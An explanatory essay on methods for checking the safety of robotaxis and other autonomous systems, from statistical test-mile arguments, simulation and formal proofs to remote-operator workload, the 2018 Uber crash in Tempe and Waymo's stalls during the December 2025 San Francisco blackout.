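A robotaxi company will release many versions of its software in the time it takes to drive 275 million miles. Strictly, each release resets the count to zero. The company may argue that because it fixes faults, each version is at least as good as the one before. Engineers have tried to formalize this argument with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults they have already removed. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its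 programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

Some of the old record may still count if the change is small. Suppose a new release affects only left turns across traffic, which make up 2 per cent of the car's miles. For these turns to add less than r to the overall death rate, their rate must be below 50r. Showing that takes 275 million / 50, or 5.5 million miles of left turns. Ordinary driving would yield that many only after another 275 million miles, but testers can seek out left turns. They must also be confident that the release changed nothing else. This is hard to establish for a retrained neural network, because the same parameters affect its output in many situations.

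Moving to a new city changes the conditions and the benchmark. NHTSA's estimated death rates for 2025 range from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A company that had driven 200 million miles in Arizona without a death could claim a death rate below the state's 1.50. To make the same claim in Massachusetts, where the rate is 0.57, it would need 526 million miles. State rates combine city streets with rural highways, so neither state's rate is quite the right benchmark for a robotaxi.

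The larger problem is that a long record may contain very little driving in the conditions that matter in the new city. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only one mile in a thousand was on snow. By the same formula, its 275,000 miles on snow rule out only a death rate there a thousand or more times that of human drivers. The full record therefore offers almost no information about driving in a snowy city.

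### How prior evidence can reduce the miles

Engineers review a car's design and test it on tracks and in simulation before its first public mile, so mileage need not be the only evidence for judging it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for system-safety engineers objects to Kalra and Paddock's calculation on these grounds. The contributor and colleagues instead ask how much a developer can add to its existing claims by driving the car, which they consider a more realistic question.

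Conservative Bayesian inference can calculate this using only a partial prior belief from the developer, such as being 90 per cent sure that the death rate is no higher than some low value ε. It then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require the developer to assign a probability to every possible death rate, which would be partly invented.

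If the developer is right, the least favourable case is that the rate equals ε exactly, since a lower rate would make a clean record more likely. If the developer is wrong, the least favourable case is a rate just above the acceptable limit r, because such a car is the unacceptable one most likely to produce a clean record. With a prior confidence of θ, the probability that the rate is acceptable after n miles without a death is at least

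θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn))

Setting this equal to C gives the number of miles:

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (r − ε)

Let r be the 2013 human rate, ε a tenth of it and C 95 per cent. A developer who starts out 90 per cent confident needs 76 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who starts at 50 per cent needs 300 million, and one at 10 per cent needs 524 million. The last two numbers exceed Kalra and Paddock's because C is now the probability that the car is acceptable, whereas in their calculation it only limits how often an unacceptable car would pass.

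The method therefore saves miles only for developers with strong prior evidence. The mailing-list contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. A death during the test is also a problem if the developer has not stated a minimum plausible death rate, because the least favourable belief can then put the good case at a rate of zero, which a single death disproves.

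Conservative Bayesian inference is a fair response to the 275-million-mile requirement, but the developer needs evidence for the 90 per cent prior belief. If that evidence comes from simulations that left out snow, the developer has no good reason to hold the same belief about a snowy city. Later work in the same line of research considers changes to the car or its use, which is when a prior belief most needs to be re-examined.

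### Choosing scenarios

Most miles are uneventful, so testers save time by going straight to the interesting situations. They describe a scenario by factors such as rain, light, the car's speed and a pedestrian's clothing, choose a value for each, and test the car in that scenario on a track or in simulation.

If each scenario takes one minute, a thousand computers simulating in real time could run all 9,765,625 combinations of ten factors with five values each in about a week, which no test track could do. With twenty factors, they would need about 180,000 years.

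Pairwise testing greatly reduces the number of scenarios. Testers choose scenarios so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each scenario covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 scenarios are necessary, and around 50 are usually enough. The reasoning is that many software faults appear when just one or two factors have particular values.

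Pairwise testing can miss the robotaxi that cannot stop on a wet night, because that failure requires rain, darkness, dark clothing and a speed of 65 km/h together. A pairwise set must contain rain and darkness together, but perhaps only in a scenario where the car is driving at 30 km/h and stops easily. There are 131,250 possible combinations of four values, and 50 scenarios cover at most 10,500 of them, or 8 per cent. Testers can add a combination they suspect by hand, and they can also require every combination of three or four values, though this takes many more scenarios. But they will not find a failure caused by standing water if standing water is not among the factors.

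A pairwise set also gives a poor estimate of how often the car will fail in service. It includes rare and common conditions in roughly equal numbers, so a pass rate of 98 per cent applies to driving in which fog is about as common as clear weather.

### Giving the ODD probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) makes this objection to combinatorial testing in general. He imagines an image classifier that recognizes 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 per cent. Both testers calculated correctly, but neither test set had the same ratio of cats to dogs as the place where the classifier would be used.

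Wiesbrock, of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, proposes adding probabilities to the ODD. The modeller first lists the things that can occur and divides their properties into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. The modeller then states how common each class is and how the factors influence one another, for instance that tight curves are rarer on high-speed railway lines. An algorithm turns these statements into a Bayesian network, a graph that shows the probability of each factor's values given the values of others. The modeller therefore does not have to fill in a huge table of conditional probabilities.

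Testers draw scenarios at random from the network, so common conditions appear often and rare ones seldom. Each draw first specifies broad categories, such as a "fast" vehicle (50 to 150 km/h), and the software then picks exact values, such as 87 km/h. Testers can also reuse old results by weighting each one to correct for how over-represented its class was, but they cannot do this for a class with no results.

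A good average can hide a bad result for one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin but 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally common, the average is close to 1 in 100 million and may satisfy the requirement. He proposes setting a separate target for each group and sampling within it. The same approach would work for snow or night driving, but each added group or condition requires its own large sample.

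Those samples grow quickly as the target becomes stricter. Wiesbrock's formula requires about 31,500 test cases to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, with a 5 per cent risk of error in either direction. For a target of 1 in a million, it requires about 31.5 million. Representative sampling makes the result meaningful, but measuring rare failures still takes about as much testing as it did on the road. Wiesbrock therefore recommends generating the test cases in simulation.

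So far, Wiesbrock has demonstrated the idea with what he calls a rudimentary railway model, used to prepare tests for an obstacle detector. It contains a train, two crossing roads, some cars and signals, a station and a wood. Many of its distributions are uniform, and cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing. He cites earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did better than combinatorial selection, but a detailed comparison on a concrete AI system has yet to be done.

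The proposal makes the assumptions about frequency explicit, so a customer or regulator can dispute them before testing starts. This improves on a pass rate with no stated population, but the proposal also assumes the model includes everything relevant in the ODD. A condition that nobody listed effectively gets a probability of zero, so sampling will never produce it.

### Looking for rare crashes in simulation

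Importance sampling reduces the number of test runs needed to measure rare failures by making them more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. If a scenario x has probability p(x) in service and testers generate it with probability q(x), they multiply its result by the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated crash probability is the average weighted result over all runs.

Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, somebody in dark clothes steps out on a wet night. The robotaxi hits 5 per cent of these people and nobody else, so its true crash probability is 5 in a million encounters. A million ordinary simulated encounters would produce only about five crashes, too few for a precise estimate.

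With importance sampling, testers can use just 10,000 runs and set half of them on wet nights with a dark-clothed pedestrian. These 5,000 runs produce about 250 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again 5 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million runs to observe as many crashes.

This saving depends on the testers knowing how common the dangerous scenario is. If dark-clothed pedestrians step out ten times as often in a new city, the real crash probability there is 50 in a million, and the simulation will not reveal the error. The testers must also generate every kind of scenario that can cause a crash. If q(x) is zero for a scenario, it is never simulated, and the estimate leaves out the crashes it would cause. The method is therefore well suited to measuring dangers that engineers already suspect.

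Adaptive stress testing needs less guidance about which scenarios are dangerous. A search algorithm controls the simulated environment, moving pedestrians and adding errors to the sensor readings to try to make the car crash. It receives a reward for a crash, a penalty for a miss that grows with the distance, and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Over many runs, it learns to produce the most likely crashes it can find.

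The last penalty matters because any car will crash if a pedestrian suddenly leaps in front of it. If engineers model disturbances with a normal distribution, a disturbance z standard deviations from the mean contributes −z²/2 to the logarithm of the scenario's likelihood. A single leap at six standard deviations lowers this log-likelihood by 18, while three slight hesitations at 1.5 standard deviations lower it by about 3.4 in total. The second scenario is about two million times as likely under the model, so the search ranks it higher, and engineers also learn more from it.

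The search produces a set of simulated crashes whose causes engineers can study and fix. It does not give a crash rate, and a search that finds no crashes may have missed some. The algorithm can combine disturbances in ways nobody thought of, but it can use only the disturbances engineers have given it, so it cannot flood the underpass in a simulation that contains no water.

### Checking the simulator

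All of this assumes that the simulated car behaves like the real one, and the simulation of the debris-grasping arm did not always match the real arm. Engineers check a simulator by running the same scenario in it and on a track, then comparing quantities such as stopping distance. If simulated stops are accurate only to within 2 metres, a simulation in which the car misses a pedestrian by 1 metre is weak evidence that the real car would miss.

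A simulator's accuracy in tested conditions may not extend to others. If a braking model matches track tests on dry and wet asphalt, that is little evidence that it is accurate on ice, where the tyres behave differently. A simulator can also be good enough for testing the brakes but useless for testing the perception software, if its camera images lack realistic glare and raindrops. Its simulated pedestrians may not react to an approaching car as people do.

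The number of comparisons between simulation and reality also limits how strong the final claim can be. The real crash probability is at most the simulated crash probability plus the probability that the simulator and reality disagree about the outcome. Suppose engineers repeat 300 randomly chosen scenarios on a track and the outcomes always agree. By the formula for test miles, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the two disagree in less than 1 per cent of such scenarios. Even if the simulated crash probability is 5 in a million, they can then claim only that the real one is below about 1 in 100.

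To claim more, engineers need some other reason to trust the simulator. They have well-tested physics for braking but nothing comparable for how a frightened cyclist behaves. Simulation is still the cheapest way to find faults, and engineers can confirm a suspicious result on the track, but a very low simulated crash rate deserves much less trust than a crash found in simulation.

### Feeding the software bad data

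Unlike the methods so far, which vary the world around the car, robustness testing varies the data inside it to find out what happens when a sensor fails or another component sends invalid data. A team at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center tested more than 25 autonomy systems this way over about ten years.

Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues describe the method in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021). They record the messages a robot's components send one another during a demonstration or an ordinary test. They then replay the recording with altered values, such as a negative speed or an impossible joint position, and observe how the software reacts. Because the rest of the recording is unchanged, the altered message arrives during otherwise normal operation.

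Software testers usually check whether bad input makes a program stop running. Zizyte and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a robot, which can keep running and do something dangerous. They also check invariants, which are conditions that must always hold for the robot to be safe. An invariant might limit the robot's speed or require it to stop within two seconds of an emergency signal.

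System A, an unmanned ground vehicle, was the only mature system in this analysis that came with a concrete safety specification. The team found 27 distinct bugs in it, 22 of them only through invariant checks. Across nine systems, the team's table lists 75 bugs, of which 38 violated an invariant, although the text gives different numbers for two of the systems. All nine systems had at least one violation, including the five proprietary ones, which had already passed validation in a simulated or real operating environment.

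Some of the bugs were elementary. Several systems broke their speed limits when they received a negative speed or "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. A check that only rejects speeds above the limit lets both through, because a negative number is below the limit and any comparison with "not a number" is false. The drone software ArduPilot broke its speed limit even in normal operation. It limited the speed along each of two axes separately, but a drone moving at 4 metres per second along both travels at 5.7 metres per second.

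One bug allowed an assistive robot to hit itself with its own arm. The team reported the bug, but the developers did not fix it, and the robot later hit itself in use, damaging the tool at the end of its arm beyond repair. This is only one case, but it shows that corrupted test messages can reveal failures that also occur in practice.

Most of the systems the team tested had no testable safety specification in their design documents, so the team worked out simple invariants from user documentation and normal behaviour. These were still enough to find bugs. The method therefore takes fairly little effort, but the invariants may leave out rules the developers had in mind and never wrote down.

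Robustness testing can reveal that software mishandles faulty data, but unfamiliar surroundings often produce correctly formatted data. The car at the flooded road in San Antonio detected the water and continued. A test that corrupts messages would probably not have found this fault unless someone had also written an invariant against entering deep water.

### Proving that a car will stop

Testing always leaves some cases untried. A formal proof can cover every case, including infinitely many speeds and distances, if engineers can describe the system and its surroundings mathematically. The proof establishes that if the environment satisfies E, the system satisfies S, as in the delivery robot's specification for a crossing.

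Take the robotaxi on a wet night. Let E consist of three conditions: any obstacle is stationary, it comes into the car's view at least 35 metres ahead, and the road allows a braking deceleration a of at least 3.9 metres per second squared. Let S be that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. The software checks the distance every half-second, an interval of τ. At speed v, the car may travel vτ before it starts braking and then needs v²/(2a) to stop. Its speed must therefore satisfy

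vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ 35 metres

This gives a maximum of about 14.7 metres per second, or 53 km/h, compared with the 65 km/h in the ODD.

The proof is about the distance d between the car and the obstacle. At each check, the software lets the car continue only if d is at least vτ + v²/(2a), and otherwise brakes. It is enough to show that d never falls below v²/(2a), the distance the car needs to stop.

1. When the obstacle comes into view, the speed limit ensures that d is at least vτ + v²/(2a).
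2. Before the next check, the car uses up at most vτ of this distance, so d is still at least v²/(2a). The same is true each time the software decides to keep going.
3. While the car brakes, every metre it travels shortens its remaining stopping distance by at least a metre, so d stays at least as large as v²/(2a).
4. When the speed reaches zero, d is at least zero, so the car has not hit the obstacle.

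A proof can cover every speed and distance, which no amount of test driving could do. Engineers can check the proof by computer and use it to design the software, because it specifies exactly how fast the car may drive. But they still need to show that the actual program and brakes match the mathematical description.

On ice, where the deceleration may be only 1 metre per second squared, the same car could hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h. The proof would still be correct, because E requires better grip than ice provides. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead also violates E. Engineers could weaken E to include such pedestrians, but the car would then have to drive very slowly past every parked van. If E covered every possible event, the car could barely move, so someone has to decide which events to leave out.

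Whether the 35-metre condition holds depends on the car's own perception software as well as on the darkness and the pedestrian's clothing. Engineers often divide such a proof between components, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. The guarantee is that the perception software will detect obstacles at 35 metres under certain conditions, and the proof for the braking software assumes this. Engineers have to prove both parts to prove the whole car safe.

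Engineers usually cannot prove that perception software is correct. A proof that it detects every pedestrian would need an exact definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody has one, so engineers train a neural network on examples instead. When a network mistakes a cat for a dog, Wiesbrock notes, engineers cannot find a faulty line of code to repair. Existing tools can prove narrower properties, for example that a network will classify one particular photograph the same way if every pixel changes slightly, but that proof does not cover a photograph of a different person.

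Engineers must therefore support the perception guarantee with tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians at 35 metres on wet nights, they need about 30,000 representative encounters without a miss. The proof makes this evidence more useful because it shows what perception must achieve for the car to stop. But the conclusion for the whole car is statistical, and it depends on the test encounters resembling those the car will meet in service.

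The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it can establish | What it assumes about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | The death rate is below a limit, at a stated confidence | Future driving has the same mix of conditions as the test |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The probability that the rate is acceptable, given earlier evidence | As for test miles, and the earlier evidence also applies in those conditions |
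| Pairwise scenarios | The car passes tests containing every pair of listed values | The list includes every factor that matters, and no failure needs three or more particular values |
| Sampling from a probabilistic ODD | The failure rate across the modelled conditions | The model includes every relevant condition at the right frequency |
| Importance sampling | The rate of rare crashes, from far fewer runs | The frequencies are right, and the runs include every kind of crash |
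| Adaptive stress testing | Examples of plausible crashes | The model of disturbances includes those that occur in service |
| Simulation | How the car behaves in a simulated world | The simulator is accurate enough in the conditions of use |
| Robustness testing | Faulty data that makes the system break a safety rule | Real faults resemble the altered messages |
| Formal proof | S holds in every case where E holds | E is true |

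## Checking that a system can support its operator

All of these methods test the machine alone. But a level 3 car also needs a person who can take over when prompted, and a robotaxi facing an unusual lane closure may need a remote operator's advice. The outcome then depends partly on how well the machine supports that person, which a crash rate from a simulation with no person in it does not measure.

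### A property of the machine and the person together

An autonomous system supports its operator if it does the delegated task, warns the operator in time when it needs help, hands over control in a state that a person can manage, asks questions the operator can answer, and behaves as the operator expects. Each of these conditions involves the operator as well as the system. For example, an operator can easily answer "Is the lane on the left clear?" with a sharp picture from the left-hand camera, but can't answer it if the picture has frozen.

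In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how machines can influence people's trust in them, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) treat autonomy as something a user delegates, much as a supervisor gives work to a subordinate. On this view, the operator needs to know whether the machine can do the task within the operator's goals and constraints, but does not need to follow its reasoning in detail. For example, a delivery robot might deliver groceries by cutting through a flower bed, which its operator would not have allowed.

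One machine can perform better than another and still give its operator worse support. Suppose one delivery robot gets stuck every 10 kilometres and sends a clear picture and a question about whether it can pass to the left of a bin. The operator answers in 10 seconds. A second robot gets stuck every 20 kilometres, but it sends an error code, and the operator needs three minutes to work out what happened. Over 100 kilometres, the first robot takes up 100 seconds of the operator's time and the second takes up 900. The second robot would still score better on a test that counted only how often each one got stuck.

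Asking a person also helps only if the person is right more often than the machine would have been. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and then consulted a remote worker, who gave it incorrect information, and the car drove past the bus. The Czech report *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* (Volny.centrum.cz) attributes this account to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's initial response was correct, so a test of the car alone might have found nothing wrong. To find such failures, testers have to show remote workers the pictures and questions they would get in service, give them the same few seconds to answer, and count the wrong answers.

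### How long a person needs to take over

Takeover tests usually take place in a driving simulator. A volunteer sits in a mock-up of a car and may read or play a game while the car drives itself along a simulated motorway. At some point the car sounds an alert. Researchers time how long the volunteer takes to look up, hold the wheel, and steer or brake. They also record how well the volunteer then drives, for instance how far the car swerves. The time between the alert and the hazard is called the time budget.

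*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to take back control at 70 miles per hour, with no hazard ahead and no time limit. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and about 6.1 when they were reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 26.

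The slow responses matter more than the median, because a time budget equal to the median would be too short for half the drivers. Some of the slower drivers were probably in no hurry, and people react faster in an emergency. But they may not react better, since a driver can have both hands on the wheel before noticing a motorcycle in the next lane. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds to respond to an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but their decisions were generally worse.

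Even a careful simulator study tends to overestimate how well drivers will respond to alerts in daily use. The volunteers know researchers are watching, usually drive for about an hour, and expect something to happen. The owner of a level 3 car may go for months without an alert and then get one when half asleep. Engineers can lengthen the drives and vary the hazards, but they can't easily reproduce the boredom of months without an alert.

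A remote operator has more to do before helping, such as opening the video feed and working out where the car is. Tests of remote assistance should therefore time the whole exchange, from the car's request to its next movement, and not only the operator's reaction time.

### Workload and situation awareness

A person may answer quickly in a test and still have too much to do over a whole shift. To measure workload, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also choose which factor contributed more to the workload in each of the 15 possible pairs, and a factor's weight is the number of times they choose it.

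Suppose an operator supervising eight delivery robots gives these ratings.

| Factor | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 |
| Performance (a higher rating means worse) | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted ratings add up to 970, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 65. No score marks the point at which work becomes unsafe, so the index is most useful for comparisons, such as between supervising four robots and supervising eight.

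A low score can be misleading, since an operator who has stopped checking half the robots may find the work easy. Testers therefore also measure situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer who developed the most common definition, divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. In her method, testers freeze the simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens, and ask the operator questions such as which robot has stopped, why it stopped, and which will reach a road next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

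The method measures the operator's awareness directly instead of relying on the operator's opinion of it. But the testers have to decide in advance what the operator should be aware of. If no tester thought to ask about water rising in an underpass, an operator could fail to notice it and still answer every question correctly.

### Calibrating trust

Operators also need to know when to rely on the machine. Israelsen and Ahmed use three terms from earlier research on automation. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, disuse is relying on it too little, and abuse is deploying it where it is unsuitable. An operator can be responsible for misuse and disuse, while abuse is often a manager's decision.

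Suppose a delivery robot needs its operator's approval for each of 100 road crossings, 90 of which are safe. One operator approves all 100. Another refuses the 10 unsafe crossings but also 30 safe ones, needlessly holding up 30 deliveries. The first operator misuses the robot and the second underuses it, yet both might rate their trust in it at 7 out of 10 on a questionnaire.

Israelsen and Ahmed recommend calibrating what people do with a machine, such as which tasks they give it and whether they switch it off, rather than the trust they report. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which information about a system's performance tended to raise people's stated trust, but their behaviour did not follow their ratings. A company that relied on a survey of its operators after a training course could therefore misjudge how they would use the machine.

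They also distinguish "hard" assurances, the structured evidence that engineers use for certification, from "soft" ones, features of the machine that influence its user's trust. For example, a certificate, which most operators never read, is a hard assurance, and a robot's display of how clearly it can see the road is a soft one.

How well an operator's trust is calibrated in a test depends on the test conditions. If snow reduces the share of the robot's proposals that are safe from 90 to 60 per cent, an operator who learned to trust it on dry pavements will probably approve too many. To prevent this, some systems estimate their own competence at a task and report it to the operator.

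### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerned industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it cannot handle a situation, typically an unusual and difficult one.

Automation also makes people worse at that job. An operator who has not controlled a process for months will be slow and clumsy at it because skills fade without use. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks the knowledge of recent events that comes from controlling the process by hand, and has to work out what is going on before doing anything useful. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where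 very little happens.

Making the machine more reliable therefore reduces the number of takeovers but makes each one harder. If a car needs its driver to take over once every 1,000 kilometres, someone who drives 20,000 kilometres a year practises 20 times a year. If it needs the driver once every 100,000 kilometres, the same person practises once every five years. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

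She suggests that operators regularly control the process by hand or practise in a simulator. However, she points out that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses. This also limits design-time checks, because testers can measure how well operators handle simulated emergencies but have to assume that these skills will be enough for other emergencies.

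Remote assistance avoids some of the problem, because an agent who serves hundreds of cars may answer questions all day and stay in practice. But most of those questions will be about routine problems such as double-parked vans, and the agent may be as inexperienced as anyone else in a city-wide emergency.

### A warning that came too late in Tempe

A crash in 2018 shows the danger of a company relying on a human monitor whom the machine does not warn. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car and intervene if necessary.

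According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous track, so it could not predict her path properly.

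At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases to avoid reacting to false alarms. The alert sounded only when that second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

An earlier alert might have helped. At about 44 miles per hour, the car needed roughly 28 metres to stop on a dry road, by the same formula as for the robotaxi. An alert at the first detection would have given the operator about four seconds to look up and brake. That is less than the median in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried test, but it may well be enough in an emergency, and even slightly late braking would have reduced the force of the impact. However, an alert for every uncertain object would sound constantly, and the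 operator would soon learn to ignore it.

The NTSB attributed the crash chiefly to the operator, who was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But the contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one. It could check recordings of its operators' behaviour but rarely did.

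Uber treated the operator as its main protection against software errors, so any test of that protection should have included her. A full-shift test with long uneventful stretches and an occasional hazard that the software missed might have shown that people stop watching. Removing the second crew member changed the system as much as new software would have, and a similar test could have measured the effect.

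### How many machines one person can help

Companies want each remote operator to serve many machines. A simple estimate of the possible number is called fan-out. If a machine can run alone for a time NT (neglect time) and then needs attention for a time IT (interaction time), one person can serve

N = NT / IT + 1

machines. A delivery robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help gives a fan-out of 10.

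This assumes that the operator notices each request immediately and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time machines spend waiting. A drone may wait while the operator finishes with another drone, while the operator works out what it needs, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. If these waits (WT) average two minutes for the delivery robots, the estimate becomes

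N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 9 / 3 + 1 = 4

In simulations of several identical, independent drones, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number that one person could control by up to 67 per cent. The main cause was the operator's loss of situation awareness. Even with a highly automated system that needed people only for exceptions, the number fell by 36 per cent.

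A company whose large fleet shares a pool of agents has to predict how often all the agents will be busy. Waymo said at a San Francisco hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any given time to assist its fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December 2025, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

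Suppose each car requests help once every 30 minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds. Both figures are invented. The 2,500 cars then make about 83 requests per minute, and the 70 agents can answer 140, so on average about 42 agents, or 60 per cent, are busy. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is about 6.5, so all 70 agents would hardly ever be busy at once and almost every car would get an immediate answer.

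A staffing test under these conditions would be reassuring, but it assumes that cars request help independently of one another. That is reasonable when the cause is a double-parked van, but wrong when it is a power cut that affects many cars at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025).

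Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat them as four-way stops but may occasionally request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The car typically proceeds once the answer arrives, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

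The queue calculation shows why size matters. Suppose 800 cars in the affected city now request confirmation after every 2 minutes of driving, while the other 1,700 still drive for 30 minutes between requests. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars. A waiting car makes no further requests, so the queue grows only until the agents can just keep up. If T is the number of minutes from a request to the end of the answer, then

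800 / (2 + T) + 1,700 / (30 + T) = 140

T is then about 6.6 minutes, including half a minute for the answer itself. The affected cars are stationary about three-quarters of the time, so around 610 of the 800 are stopped at any moment. Cars in other cities wait just as long, even though their traffic lights work, unless the company reserves some agents for them.

Answering every request immediately would keep about 188 agents busy, more than two and a half times as many as were on duty. The company could also reduce the number of requests. If the affected cars drove for 10 minutes between requests, 70 agents could only just keep up. Waymo took this kind of approach when it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

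The real event was less severe than this example. Hearings later established that Waymo cars had stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation of city records by the magazine Fast Company. In the example, the affected cars would make that many long stops in less than 20 minutes. The real cars crossed more than four dark signals for every long stop, which suggests that most crossings went fairly smoothly.

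Local News Matters wrote that the blackout had made more than 1,500 vehicles inoperable, probably mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo had only about half that many cars in the area, if Jacobs's figure is roughly right, and one car can stop several times.

The consequences for the city were still serious. People had to remove about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the mayor apparently did not learn this right away. More than two hours later, Mawakana wrote that the cars had cleared the reported locations before 7 p.m. and apologized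 for the "disconnect".

City staff also had trouble getting through. They called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*, says these calls went unanswered, but also quotes a city spokesperson who said staff spent most of that time on hold, with one person on the hotline for 53 minutes. A staffing test that counted only requests from cars would have missed these calls, even though firefighters may know better than the car's agent which vehicle has to move first.

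### A backlog or a lost connection

Waymo's explanation assumes that the cars could still reach its staff. CBS News gives a different account of the hearing, in which the city's 5G mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Most pulled over and parked, but in 63 reported cases a car stopped in an intersection and waited for human commands. CBS does not quote a witness on the lost connection. It also reports that, according to Waymo, the system was simply overwhelmed.

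Both accounts can be partly true. A complete loss of contact cannot explain the backlog, because cars without a connection cannot send requests. Waymo also says it directed its fleet to pull over, which it could do only for cars it could reach. But mobile service may have failed in some districts and worked in others, or been intermittent. Records of each car's connection and requests could settle the matter, but Waymo gave state regulators few details in public in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

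In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers lost communications and poor management of requests as possible causes of the jams. He adds that the cars might have rejected the advice they received because none of the available suggestions met their safety criteria. He also saw pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. Answering requests in the order they arrive would be a bad policy in that case, since a car at the back of a jam cannot move until the one in front does.

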